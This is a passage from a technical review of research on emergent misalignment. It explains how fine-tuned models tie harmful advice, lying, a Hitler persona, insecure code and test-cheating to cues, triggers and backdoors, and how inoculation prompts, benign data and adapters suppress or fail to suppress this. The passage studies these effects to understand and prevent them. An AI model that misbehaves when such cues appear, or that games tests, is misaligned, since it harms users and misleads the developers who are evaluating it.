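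The researchers then switched the adapters on and off at individual tokens. Most of the preference remained when the adapters were active only at the "Qwen" tokens, and it nearly disappeared when they were active everywhere else. When the researchers trained students with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which occur in every chat. The gate apparently responds to whatever the training examples have in common, even if it is unrelated to the trait.

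The change was close to one-dimensional. At ranks below 64, keeping only the largest component of each adapter preserved most of the effect. Copying the outputs of the early MLP layers into the original model reproduced the preference under a different system prompt and at many token positions. The offset therefore works without the name "Qwen", although the adapter normally produces it only when the name is present.

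Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, students also learned the vector less consistently with full fine-tuning. These results limit the explanation's scope, especially since full fine-tuning left clear traces in the models trained on false facts.

### Why subliminal learning needs so much data

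Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, asked whether small datasets contain too little information about the trait, or whether the information is there but noisy. In their simplified setup, the teacher is a frozen model with one known vector, Δ, added at nearly every layer, and the student has to learn that vector from number sequences.

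When the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token, it recovered Δ almost exactly from a few hundred sequences. When it trained only on the tokens the teacher had picked, as in ordinary fine-tuning, its vector stayed well short of Δ even with tens of thousands of sequences. A small dataset therefore contains enough information to recover Δ, but the random choice of each token obscures it.

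The noise matters because some parts of Δ barely affect numbers. Let λ measure how strongly a given direction in the hidden state affects the predicted numbers. After *k* training steps with learning rate η, the student has learned a share of about

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of Δ's component in that direction. Directions with a large λ come first, so the student's early vector is a distorted version of Δ. Longer training corrects the distortion, but it also amplifies the noise, whose variance in each direction approaches 1/(Nλ) for N training tokens. A direction with a hundredth of the effect on numbers therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same precision.

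The experiments followed this pattern. With 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose, while with 8,000 it kept falling until step 880. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did, as expected if the extra data mainly averages out noise. Chen and colleagues tested only single added vectors, so the explanation may not fully apply to students with LoRA adapters.

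### Changes that behavior doesn't reveal

Fine-tuning can install an offset without giving the model any recognizable new behavior, as it did in the students trained on data from randomly steered teachers. The cat-loving model suggests that a meaningful offset can be just as hard to notice. Minder and colleagues' agent identified that model's preference from web text without asking the model any questions, while Nief and colleagues found that such preferences usually fade when the system prompt changes. These were different experiments, and nobody has yet measured both the trace on unrelated text and the behavior in one such model.

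A partly open gate would explain how a model can show a clear internal trace of fine-tuning on neutral prompts and still give mostly normal answers. Halving a constant offset nearly eliminated the traits in Gröger and colleagues' experiments, so a half-open gate could let through too little of the offset to change most answers. Ordinary answers on unrelated topics are therefore weak evidence that the gate is shut, and a cue that opens it somewhat further could bring the behavior back.

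A trace also does not show that a model will misbehave, since a random vector leaves one too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the same comparison to backdoors. The comparison may help to find them, but it can work on ordinary text only if some of the offset is present without the trigger.

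## Harmful examples diluted with benign ones

If every training example is harmful, a gate that opens on other subjects costs nothing in training. Benign examples supply the missing contrast. They are also the realistic case, since harmful examples usually reach a training set among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested two ways of adding benign examples: mixing them into the harmful data, and training on them afterwards. Both made models look aligned on ordinary questions, but cues from the harmful data could still bring some misalignment back. (The same was true of inoculation prompts, which the paper also tested.)

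The tests used the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers discarded answers that consisted of recipes or substantial code, so that a model wouldn't count as misaligned merely for repeating its training task.

### Poisonous fish recipes

The first experiment used the fish recipes described earlier, so harmful and benign examples looked almost the same. Recipes for fish or seafood included something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod, and all other recipes were safe. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked each test question in two versions, an ordinary one and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

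GPT-4o fine-tuned on data with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, and 1.4% when a question about a dinner party with historical figures was changed to one about a seafood dinner. These rates are imprecise because they come from 100 samples per question. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which broadly misaligned models do worse.

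The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. Cues raised its misalignment too, but it also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions when poisonous recipes made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, and more when they made up 30%.

Ordinary conversations resemble neither kind of recipe, and a partly open gate may explain why GPT-4o behaved well in them. In the worked illustration, an input halfway between the harmful and benign examples got a gate of 0.5, which may let through too little of the offset to change the answers. Mentioning fishing might then open the gate just enough to produce a few misaligned answers.

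### Insecure code mixed with chat

The second experiment mixed the original insecure-code examples with helpful answers to ordinary chat requests. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. The prompt contained no mention of security and no request for anything harmful.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, Python string |
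|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue still produced some misaligned answers when only 5% of the data was insecure code. It had no effect on the original GPT-4o. Other coding cues also worked, including web application templates and a note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer, though the note had a weaker effect. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

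Just 10% benign data was enough to keep GPT-4o's ordinary answers clean, which is consistent with the worked illustration. There, the read vector (0.05, 0.5) gives a gate of 1 on harmful examples and 0 on benign ones whatever their proportions. The proportions affect only how quickly training reaches that vector. A small share of benign data can therefore close the gate on ordinary chat while leaving it open on code.

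Misalignment under the cue rose on average with the proportion of insecure code, but on some questions, including one that offers to grant the model a wish, it peaked at an intermediate mix and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three proportions to check this, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. These questions fit the gated-offset account less well, because if more insecure code strengthens the offset or opens the gate further, misalignment should rise or stay level.

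An offset could be too strong, as it was when Gröger and colleagues doubled the strength of their vectors and the traits weakened. The filter might also have affected the results, if models trained on more code answered some questions in code and the researchers discarded those answers. Otherwise, models trained on different mixes may learn somewhat different behaviors, which one offset with an adjustable strength cannot describe.

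### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers misalignment after training might try to fix it by training the model further on good data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that about 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Their test questions contained no coding cue.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested with the cue, a Python-string prompt. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the cue. They emphasize that this is ten times the rate without the cue, but it is only about ten answers out of 2,400, concentrated in a few questions. Later benign training therefore removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment in GPT-4o too. Some also remained in GPT-4.1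 after 10,000 examples and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000.

Why would benign data leave 22.3% when mixed in and 0.41% when it comes afterwards? The worked illustration suggests an answer. Training on harmful medical advice alone ends with the read vector (10, 1)/101, which gives a gate of 1 on medical questions and 0.98 on others. Suppose the developer then trains only on other questions, whose hidden state is (10, −1), until their gate reaches 0. Gradient descent can move *a* only along (10, −1), so the result is

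*a* = (10, 1)/101 − (0.98/101)(10, −1) ≈ (0.002, 0.020)

The gate on medical questions is now 0.04. Because the two kinds of question share most of their hidden state, closing the gate on one nearly closes it on the other. In mixed training, the harmful examples keep the gate open on their own topic, and the model has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of question.

This explanation depends on later training changing the gate but not the offset. If it is correct, the model should mostly stop writing insecure code, which researchers could check directly.

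### A general offset behind a learned gate?

The insecure-code examples contain only programming tasks, yet when the cue was present, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to code. A general offset toward misbehavior, with a gate that opens on coding prompts, explains this better than a narrow offset toward writing vulnerable code, which couldn't produce such answers. Dubiński and colleagues also describe broad misalignment behind "a contextual gate".

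Harmful training seems to both shift a model's general tendencies and teach it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Even without benign data, a coding context raised GPT-4o's misalignment from 20% to 65%. The misalignment evidently already depended somewhat on context before benign data restricted it further.

But the study measured only behavior, not an offset or a gate, and at least two other mechanisms could produce the same answers. One is a weak constant offset that later layers amplify when the prompt contains a cue, much as the constant vector in Gemma 3 12B produced a working backdoor. The other is a separate offset for each of the two tendencies. Dubiński and colleagues raise this possibility, citing evidence that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations.

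A weaker offset can make a model look aligned. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) diluted harmful adapters after training by merging each with an unrelated benign adapter. Merging gives the model no new examples from which to learn when to misbehave, yet broad misalignment still faded before the narrow behavior did. Aligned answers to ordinary questions are therefore poor evidence that an input gate is blocking the offset. It is better evidence if misalignment returns when a cue is present, though later layers could also cause that return.

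### Matching the benign examples to the cue

The gated-offset hypothesis predicts that benign examples close the gate only on inputs like themselves. Adding more ordinary chat would then do little to weaken the effect of a coding or medical cue, while adding benign answers in a coding or medical context would weaken it a lot. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B in *ContextLift*.

They mixed 600 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice with 5,400 ordinary conversations. The cue was one sentence about the user's situation, placed before an unrelated question. For example, the user might mention changing the company's administrator passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck. They then tried two ways of adding 20% more benign data. The first used ordinary requests with good answers. In the second, half of the added examples were copies of ordinary requests with a sentence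 from a random training prompt attached and the good answers unchanged.

| Added benign data | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, topic cue | Bad advice on the trained topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7–2.4% | 11.5–22.0% | 82.9–95.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 1.0–1.5% | 7.5–18.3% | 77.3–94.8% |
| Half with a borrowed sentence | 1.0–1.2% | 2.0–4.1% | 83.2–93.3% |

The ranges cover the three topics. The borrowed sentences removed most of the cue's effect, but the models still gave bad advice when asked about the trained topic. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to the context of the harmful examples, and that benign examples with the same context can teach them to stop doing so.

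A further test complicates the account. Mai and Kaczér used models trained on bad advice alone, with benign data added at the same 20% rate, and varied what the copies contained:

- Copies with no extra sentence left 22% to 59% of answers misaligned under the cue, about the same as ordinary benign data.
- Copies with a sentence from everyday conversations left 6% to 22%.
- Copies with a sentence from the harmful training set left 3% to 13%.

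So sentences about unrelated everyday matters produced most of the improvement. A gate that responded only to the topic would not have closed. Perhaps the gate responds to both the topic and the presence of a personal statement before the request. Benign examples with everyday statements would then lower the gate's total response, even to a medical cue. If the behavior depends steeply on the offset's strength, that reduction could be enough to explain the improvement.

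Their version of the fish experiment is harder to explain. With 20% poisonous recipes, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time without a cue, 17.8% with a marine cue and 25.3% with a sentence about cooking. Four fifths of the recipes were safe, so cooking should have been a weaker cue than fish. The model may not have finished learning the difference, since a gate can at first respond to features that harmful and benign examples share. A sentence about cooking may also resemble a recipe request more closely than a sentence about the sea does.

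The insecure-code mixtures produced almost no misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, with or without a coding prompt. Even undiluted insecure code has little effect on this model, so the result provides little evidence about the gate.

Mai and Kaczér also read the misaligned answers that remained after they added the borrowed sentences. In most of them, the model ignored the question and gave bad advice about the situation in the cue. Some of what the standard test counts as broad misalignment is therefore the trained behavior, triggered by a passing remark. But this doesn't explain the whole effect. With only ordinary benign data added to the bad advice, between 17% and 52% of answers were misaligned even on prompts that couldn't be read as requests for advice on the trained topic.

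Adding a cue also makes a prompt longer, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment in two Qwen models. This is less of a problem for the fish questions, because many of the pairs differ by only a few words. Mai and Kaczér controlled for length with everyday sentences of the same form as their cues. In the models trained on bad advice plus ordinary benign data, the everyday sentences produced misaligned answers 1.1% of the time for security and 1.7% for law, compared with 18.9% and 41.9% for the topic cues. For medicine the rates were 11.7% and 58.2%, so some of the medical effect may be unrelated to the topic.

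The study of prompt length also found a region of the hidden states that predicts whether a set of benign examples will prevent emergent misalignment. Rewriting benign examples to fall in this region made them substantially more effective at preventing it. This fits the idea that benign data works on inputs with similar hidden states, but it doesn't show that a gate along one direction is responsible.

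### A gate without benign examples

Models may not need benign examples for contrast to tie misalignment to a cue in the prompt. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters only on bad medical advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags, and every answer followed it. After training, the models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of ordinary questions when the instruction was included, and to at most 1.0% when it was left out. Adding benign medical examples that lacked the instruction made little difference.

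This contradicts the simplest version of the prediction, in which a behavior spreads everywhere unless benign examples contain it. But the gate formula also allows a behavior to spread less widely. Suppose the instruction changes the hidden state as much as everything else in the prompt combined. Training inputs are then (10, 10), and the same inputs without the instruction are (10, 0). The shortest read vector that gives a gate of 1 in training is (0.05, 0.05), which gives a gate of 0.5 without the instruction. That may be too low to affect the answers. In the original illustration, medical content changed the hidden state much less, so the gate stayed at 0.98.

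A distinctive feature shared by every training example can therefore turn the trained behavior on or off, even though no training examples lacked that feature. The name "Qwen" in the system prompt had much the same effect in Nief and colleagues' models, which were fine-tuned to express a love of wolves. Saxena's instruction was probably an especially strong cue because it came just before the answer and the opening tag then became part of the model's own output.

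Rewording the instruction reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B but did not eliminate it. The rate fell from 21.8% with the original wording to 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer one. A gate that depends on a direction in the hidden state should respond in this graded way, while one that required the exact words would not have opened for either paraphrase.

The behavior depended less on the instruction for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice with the same instruction and no benign data, the models still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time when the instruction was absent. Saxena attributes this to the overlap between finance and general knowledge, but did not measure hidden states or establish the mechanism.

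## Inoculation prompts and the prompts that bring the behavior back

A developer can keep the training answers and change the prompts instead of adding benign examples. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to every training prompt, then removes the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) and a parallel study by Wichers and colleagues introduced the method. In the parallel study, which Anthropic summarized, the instruction encouraged models to cheat on programming tests.

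In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers written in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated requests in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

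The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure-code examples. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. This suggests the narrow and broad behaviors rely on at least partly separate changes, since a single offset would have weakened both.

### Two explanations

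Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. If the model already expects a malicious answer, training has less reason to change the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea in a formula. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

A(x, y) = log P(y | x, with the instruction) − log P(y | x, without it)

where P is the original model's probability. The larger A is, the less training has to add. Suppose that a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, and that training aims for 0.5. Training then has to raise the log-probability by 6.2 without the instruction but only by 1.6 with it.

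Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, describe a different effect, which they call conditionalization. A model may learn the behavior fully but show it only when the prompt resembles the training prompts. Any pattern shared by all the training examples could cause this, so an instruction could do it without mentioning the unwanted behavior, as the formatting instruction did in Saxena's experiments.

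Under the gated-offset hypothesis, one explanation concerns the size of the learned offset and the other concerns its gate. Suppose the training answers require a misbehavior offset of strength 1. If the instruction produces 0.6, the weights need to add only 0.4. If the gate also halves the learned offset when the instruction is absent, 0.2 remains in ordinary use. An irrelevant instruction would produce none of the offset, so the weights would learn the full 1, and the gate would reduce that to 0.5.

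Both effects can occur in the same model, and both would make it behave better once the instruction is removed. Harmless prompts that don't make the original model misbehave can help distinguish them. These prompts should have little effect on the fine-tuned model if it learned little, but some may trigger the behavior if the model learned it behind a gate.

In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers's team proposes a stronger version of the first explanation. On this view, the instruction makes the model behave worse than the behavior in the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. If the instruction in the example above produced an offset of 1.3, the weights would learn an offset of −0.3.

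### Which instructions work

Tan and colleagues compared four instructions on the insecure-code data. The general one about a malicious assistant reduced emergent misalignment, as did a specific one saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the specific instruction, but no mention of errors, didn't reduce it, and neither did a meaningless string. All four were equally constant across the training examples, so constancy alone can't explain why only two reduced misalignment.

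*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports similar results for three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the behavior worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained when the instruction was present at test time. If the instruction had only reopened a gate, none of the protection should have remained, so these models probably learned less of the behavior.

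The instruction's effect also depends on what the model already associates with it. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

The exact wording of an inoculation prompt can matter more than its meaning. "You are malicious" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective. When student models were trained on number sequences from a teacher model that loved owls, an instruction to hate owls prevented them from acquiring the preference, but an instruction to love birds did not. Perhaps the instruction only has to make owls prominent in the model's hidden states, whatever attitude it expresses toward them.

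A backdoor tests more precisely whether the instruction produces part of the behavior. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure-code examples containing a trigger with 6,000 secure ones without it. Telling the model that it was always malicious did little to prevent the backdoor, but telling it that it was malicious *only when the prompt contained an unusual token* worked well, even though the instruction didn't identify the token.

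The data requires an offset of 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. An instruction that adds 0.6 everywhere leaves the model to learn 0.4 with the trigger and −0.6 without it. These still differ by 1, so the model needs a gate that responds to the trigger. An instruction that adds its offset only when the trigger is present reduces that difference.

Riché and Warncke's results favor conditionalization more. They repeated and extended seven inoculation experiments and found that irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about the planet Venus, could also suppress some learned traits. In one experiment, they trained a model on playful French answers, with the same request for playfulness in every prompt. Without the request, the trained model was neither playful nor inclined to speak French. Training with thousands of rephrasings of the request instead restored most of the French but increased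 playfulness only slightly. A gate could explain this, because prompts with varied wording share fewer features that could trigger it.

Rephrasing usually had a drawback, and on insecure code it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. The pattern didn't always hold, since irrelevant instructions strengthened both habits in the experiment with Spanish and capitals. Riché and Warncke trained only one model per condition and couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalization.

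### Harmless prompts that bring the behavior back

Tan and colleagues had noticed that "You write secure code" could make an inoculated insecure-code model misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues tested more such prompts on eight GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the malicious-assistant instruction. The models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as truthful or "maximally truth-seeking", and especially often when it told them not to worry about offending people. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. The inoculated models must therefore have learned some misbehavior that harmless prompts could bring out.

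The same thing happens after training on insecure code that users request for teaching purposes, which had seemed not to cause emergent misalignment. The teaching context gives an innocent reason for the code, much as an inoculation prompt would, although its wording varies between examples. Dubiński and colleagues put the usual test questions into a request for class materials, and GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, so the effect is not reliable across models.

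A third experiment trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The questions behind those 90 answers share an unusual formatting instruction, which acts as a trigger for the Hitler persona. When a prompt included this trigger, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

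Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent. Restoring the instruction made the persona appear nearly 100% of the time, well above the rate without inoculation. The persona also returned with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

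A gate that responds to direction in the hidden state could behave this way, because an instruction and its negation share most of their words and their subject. But the results varied between training runs. With the instruction to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The choice of instruction can evidently make the gate much more selective.

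### Training on the model's own answers

The explanation that less is learned also predicts that training will leave less behind if the model wrote the training answers itself while following the inoculation prompt, because those answers should be unsurprising. Training on a model's own answers is called on-policy training, and training on another model's answers is off-policy.

Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to be truthful otherwise. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each model's answers, using the same instruction. They discarded answers containing any word that began with "a" so that GPT-4.1 would have something to learn.

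With the instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers (on-policy training), compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. After on-policy training, a similar harmless instruction and an opposite one produced no misalignment. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. In a wider comparison using those two models, conditional misalignment was greater when the training answers were less likely under the model. This fits the idea that the model learns whatever in the training answers the instruction doesn't account for.

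Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, seem to help too. They can provide an innocent explanation, for instance that the user wants a wrong answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B and measured misalignment with the inoculation prompt restored:

| Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
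| Written with reasoning, traces removed | 6.3% |
| Written with reasoning, traces included | 3.1% |

Most of the reduction occurred even though the training data contained no reasoning text. This may be because Qwen's answers differed when it reasoned first, or because the empty reasoning tags left in the data had an effect. The reasoning traces directly account for only the last 3.2 points.

These results may help explain why Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where its models learned from their own answers and reasoned before answering. But Anthropic tested the models without the training instruction, so those figures don't rule out conditional misalignment. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's coauthors, notes that general instructions worked well in reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed answers required quite specific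 ones.

### Hidden-state similarity

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence so far about what makes a harmless prompt bring the behavior back. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, with the malicious-assistant instruction in every example. They then tried 18 system prompts, including requests for bad advice, ordinary professional roles and an empty prompt.

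With no system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.1% with the training instruction. Some of that increase may come from the models simply following the instruction, which tells them to be malicious. A more informative test is whether the models' hidden states predict which other prompts bring the behavior back.

To measure similarity, Kwon and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They averaged these states over all the inoculated training examples to get a reference vector μ. For each system prompt, they then averaged the cosine similarity between μ and the hidden state over a separate set of questions, none of which appeared in the test of behavior.

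This measure is closely related to the gate in the worked illustration with medical questions. There, the shortest read vector was the training hidden state divided by its squared length. If μ is the training state, the gate on a new input x is

*a*·x = (μ·x)/‖μ‖² = (‖x‖/‖μ‖) cos(x, μ)

The gate is therefore close to the cosine similarity when hidden states have similar lengths. A real model has many adapters, each with its own input, so this similarity at best summarizes their gates.

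Kwon and colleagues compared it with the similarity between the texts of the test prompt and the training instruction, as measured by a separate language model. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the prompts in exactly the same order as their misbehavior rates and −1 if it puts them in reverse order. They also repeated the test with models trained on capitalized answers in several languages and inoculated against capitals:

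| Behavior | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The list of prompts suggests why text similarity failed for capitals. "Do not write in uppercase" is close in subject to "You always capitalize your responses" but has the opposite meaning. "Respond as a town crier" doesn't mention capitals but might well encourage them.

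The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation for each model and behavior, an advantage that text similarity didn't have. They say they compared layers on a held-out set of prompts, which should limit the bias. For misalignment, the best layers were 16 in the smaller model and 32 in the larger one. For capitals, they were 27 and 47, near the end of each network.

A hidden state so close to the output may already encode the choice to start with a capital letter. The similarity would then partly measure the behavior rather than its cause. The middle-layer results for misalignment are better evidence, but they come from fine-tuned models, whose hidden states already include any offset added at earlier layers. A high similarity could therefore result from an open gate as well as cause it.

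Prompts containing harmful requests may also raise both the similarity and the misbehavior without any learned gate. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, so the results support a gate that responds to the hidden state but do not establish that one exists. To test for causation, researchers could move the hidden state toward μ without changing the prompt and check whether misbehavior rises, including in the original model.

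### Preventative steering and inoculation adapters

If an inoculation prompt works by supplying part of the unwanted offset, a steering vector should be able to do the same. Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait throughout training and removes it afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt similarly steered toward the misalignment direction during training, which leaves less of the offset for training to add to the weights.

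In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the vector with a LoRA adapter. They train this inoculation adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on data that shows both wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they keep only the second adapter.

In one experiment, a model was trained on dangerous extreme-sports advice written in French. The aim was for it to learn to write in French without developing emergent misalignment. The inoculation adapter was trained on ordinary chat questions with deliberately misaligned answers, which had no special connection to sports or French. The adapter suppressed misalignment more than an inoculation prompt did and preserved a similar amount of French.

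An adapter can also supply behavior that no prompt can elicit. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher, which the original model couldn't produce on request. When trained with an inoculation adapter for the cipher, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French in its training data was encoded. An inoculation prompt didn't stop the model from learning the cipher.

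Two variants add trainable gates. In the gated version, the frozen inoculation adapter contributes

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + d)

where W and d are trainable and σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the adapter's directions therefore has its own extra gate, which starts half open. These gates learn 30 times as fast as the second adapter, so they can adjust before it has learned much. In the complementary version, the second adapter also gets gates, equal to 1 − g(x). The more the inoculation adapter contributes, the less the second adapter does.

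Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine experiments with five families of models. They looked for accidental triggers in three of these, using system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the training topic. The comparison shows a trade-off:

| Method | Wanted traits kept | Unwanted traits suppressed | Accidental triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
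| Inoculation prompt | About as many as with ordinary training | Less than with the plain adapter | Many, often strong |
| Plain inoculation adapter | Fewest of the three adapter versions | Most strongly | None found |
| Gated adapter | More than the plain adapter | Less strongly | A few, weak |
| Complementary gates | About as many as with ordinary training | Least of the three adapter versions | Several, but weaker than with prompts |

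Preventative steering kept wanted traits about as well as the gated adapter and suppressed unwanted ones about as well as complementary gates. On average, the adapters were better than prompts or steering at keeping wanted traits while suppressing unwanted ones. But the confidence intervals are wide and results varied greatly between experiments, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An automated search found no new triggers for the plain or gated adapters, but Riché and colleagues regard this result as weak evidence.

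Removing the gates after training may cause some of the trade-off. In the complementary version, the second adapter trains at reduced strength but runs at full strength afterwards. If its gates had averaged one half, its contribution on the same inputs would double. That could help preserve wanted traits, but it could also strengthen any unwanted behavior the adapter had learned.

Inoculation adapters don't fully avoid conditionalization either. A frozen adapter for an *unrelated* trait somewhat reduced both wanted and unwanted traits, whereas one with random weights had little effect. The adapter trained alongside the frozen one may have learned to respond to the frozen adapter's output. As in the earlier two-adapter example, one adapter's offset can help open a later adapter's gate, so removing the frozen adapter can partly close that gate. A user's prompt is less likely to recreate this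 internal signal by accident than to resemble an English instruction, which would explain why the plain adapter produced no accidental triggers.

### A new token as the instruction

Another way to avoid accidental triggers is to use an instruction that no user would write. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. They first trained the model on documents describing a "quarantine" mode, marked by this token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token in every system prompt.

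The new token reduced misbehavior when it was absent from the prompt, but ordinary English words brought the behavior back:

| Model and test prompt | Harmful advice | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same training prompts, without the earlier documents or the new token | 49% | 41% |
| Full method, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Full method, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
| Full method, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
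| Full method, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |

None of these test prompts contained the new token, and the model almost never misbehaved on them before the harmful fine-tuning. The word "quarantine" restored nearly all of the misbehavior that the method had suppressed. The model had therefore learned much of the behavior and tied it to a context that related words could evoke. Since the training prompts alone gave no protection, the association from the earlier documents must have contributed to it.

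The method also reduced misbehavior, though generally by less, when the documents were not about harm and instead described a mode in which the model related everything to baking. Results were best with 300 million tokens of documents and worse with 1.8 billion. The same settings did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model.

Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 versions of the instruction, reduced harmful advice more than the new token did and reduced broad misalignment by about the same amount. Inoculation can therefore still work when the instruction is rephrased, at least moderately.

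In reinforcement learning, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models both for dangerous advice and for following detailed formatting rules. Adding similar rules to the test questions increased misbehavior in the models trained with the new token, even when the prompt didn't include that token, but barely affected the models trained with an inoculation prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the latter models had already associated misbehavior with the inoculation prompt, and so associated it less with the formatting. Training may therefore tie unwanted behavior to a cue other than the one the developer chose.

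## Aligned training data that causes misbehavior in similar contexts

Benign examples and inoculation prompts are remedies for training data that contains bad answers. A developer might prefer to filter out the bad answers before training, but Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, showed that filtering isn't always enough. They trained models only on answers that were acceptable in their own setting, and the models then gave similar answers in settings where those answers were wrong. The researchers call this context confusion. (Breunig (2025), in *Cat Facts Cause Context Confusion*, uses the term for a different problem, in which superfluous text in a prompt makes the answer worse.)

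### Three pairs of contexts

Each experiment pairs a training context with a test context:

| Pair | Acceptable training answers | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
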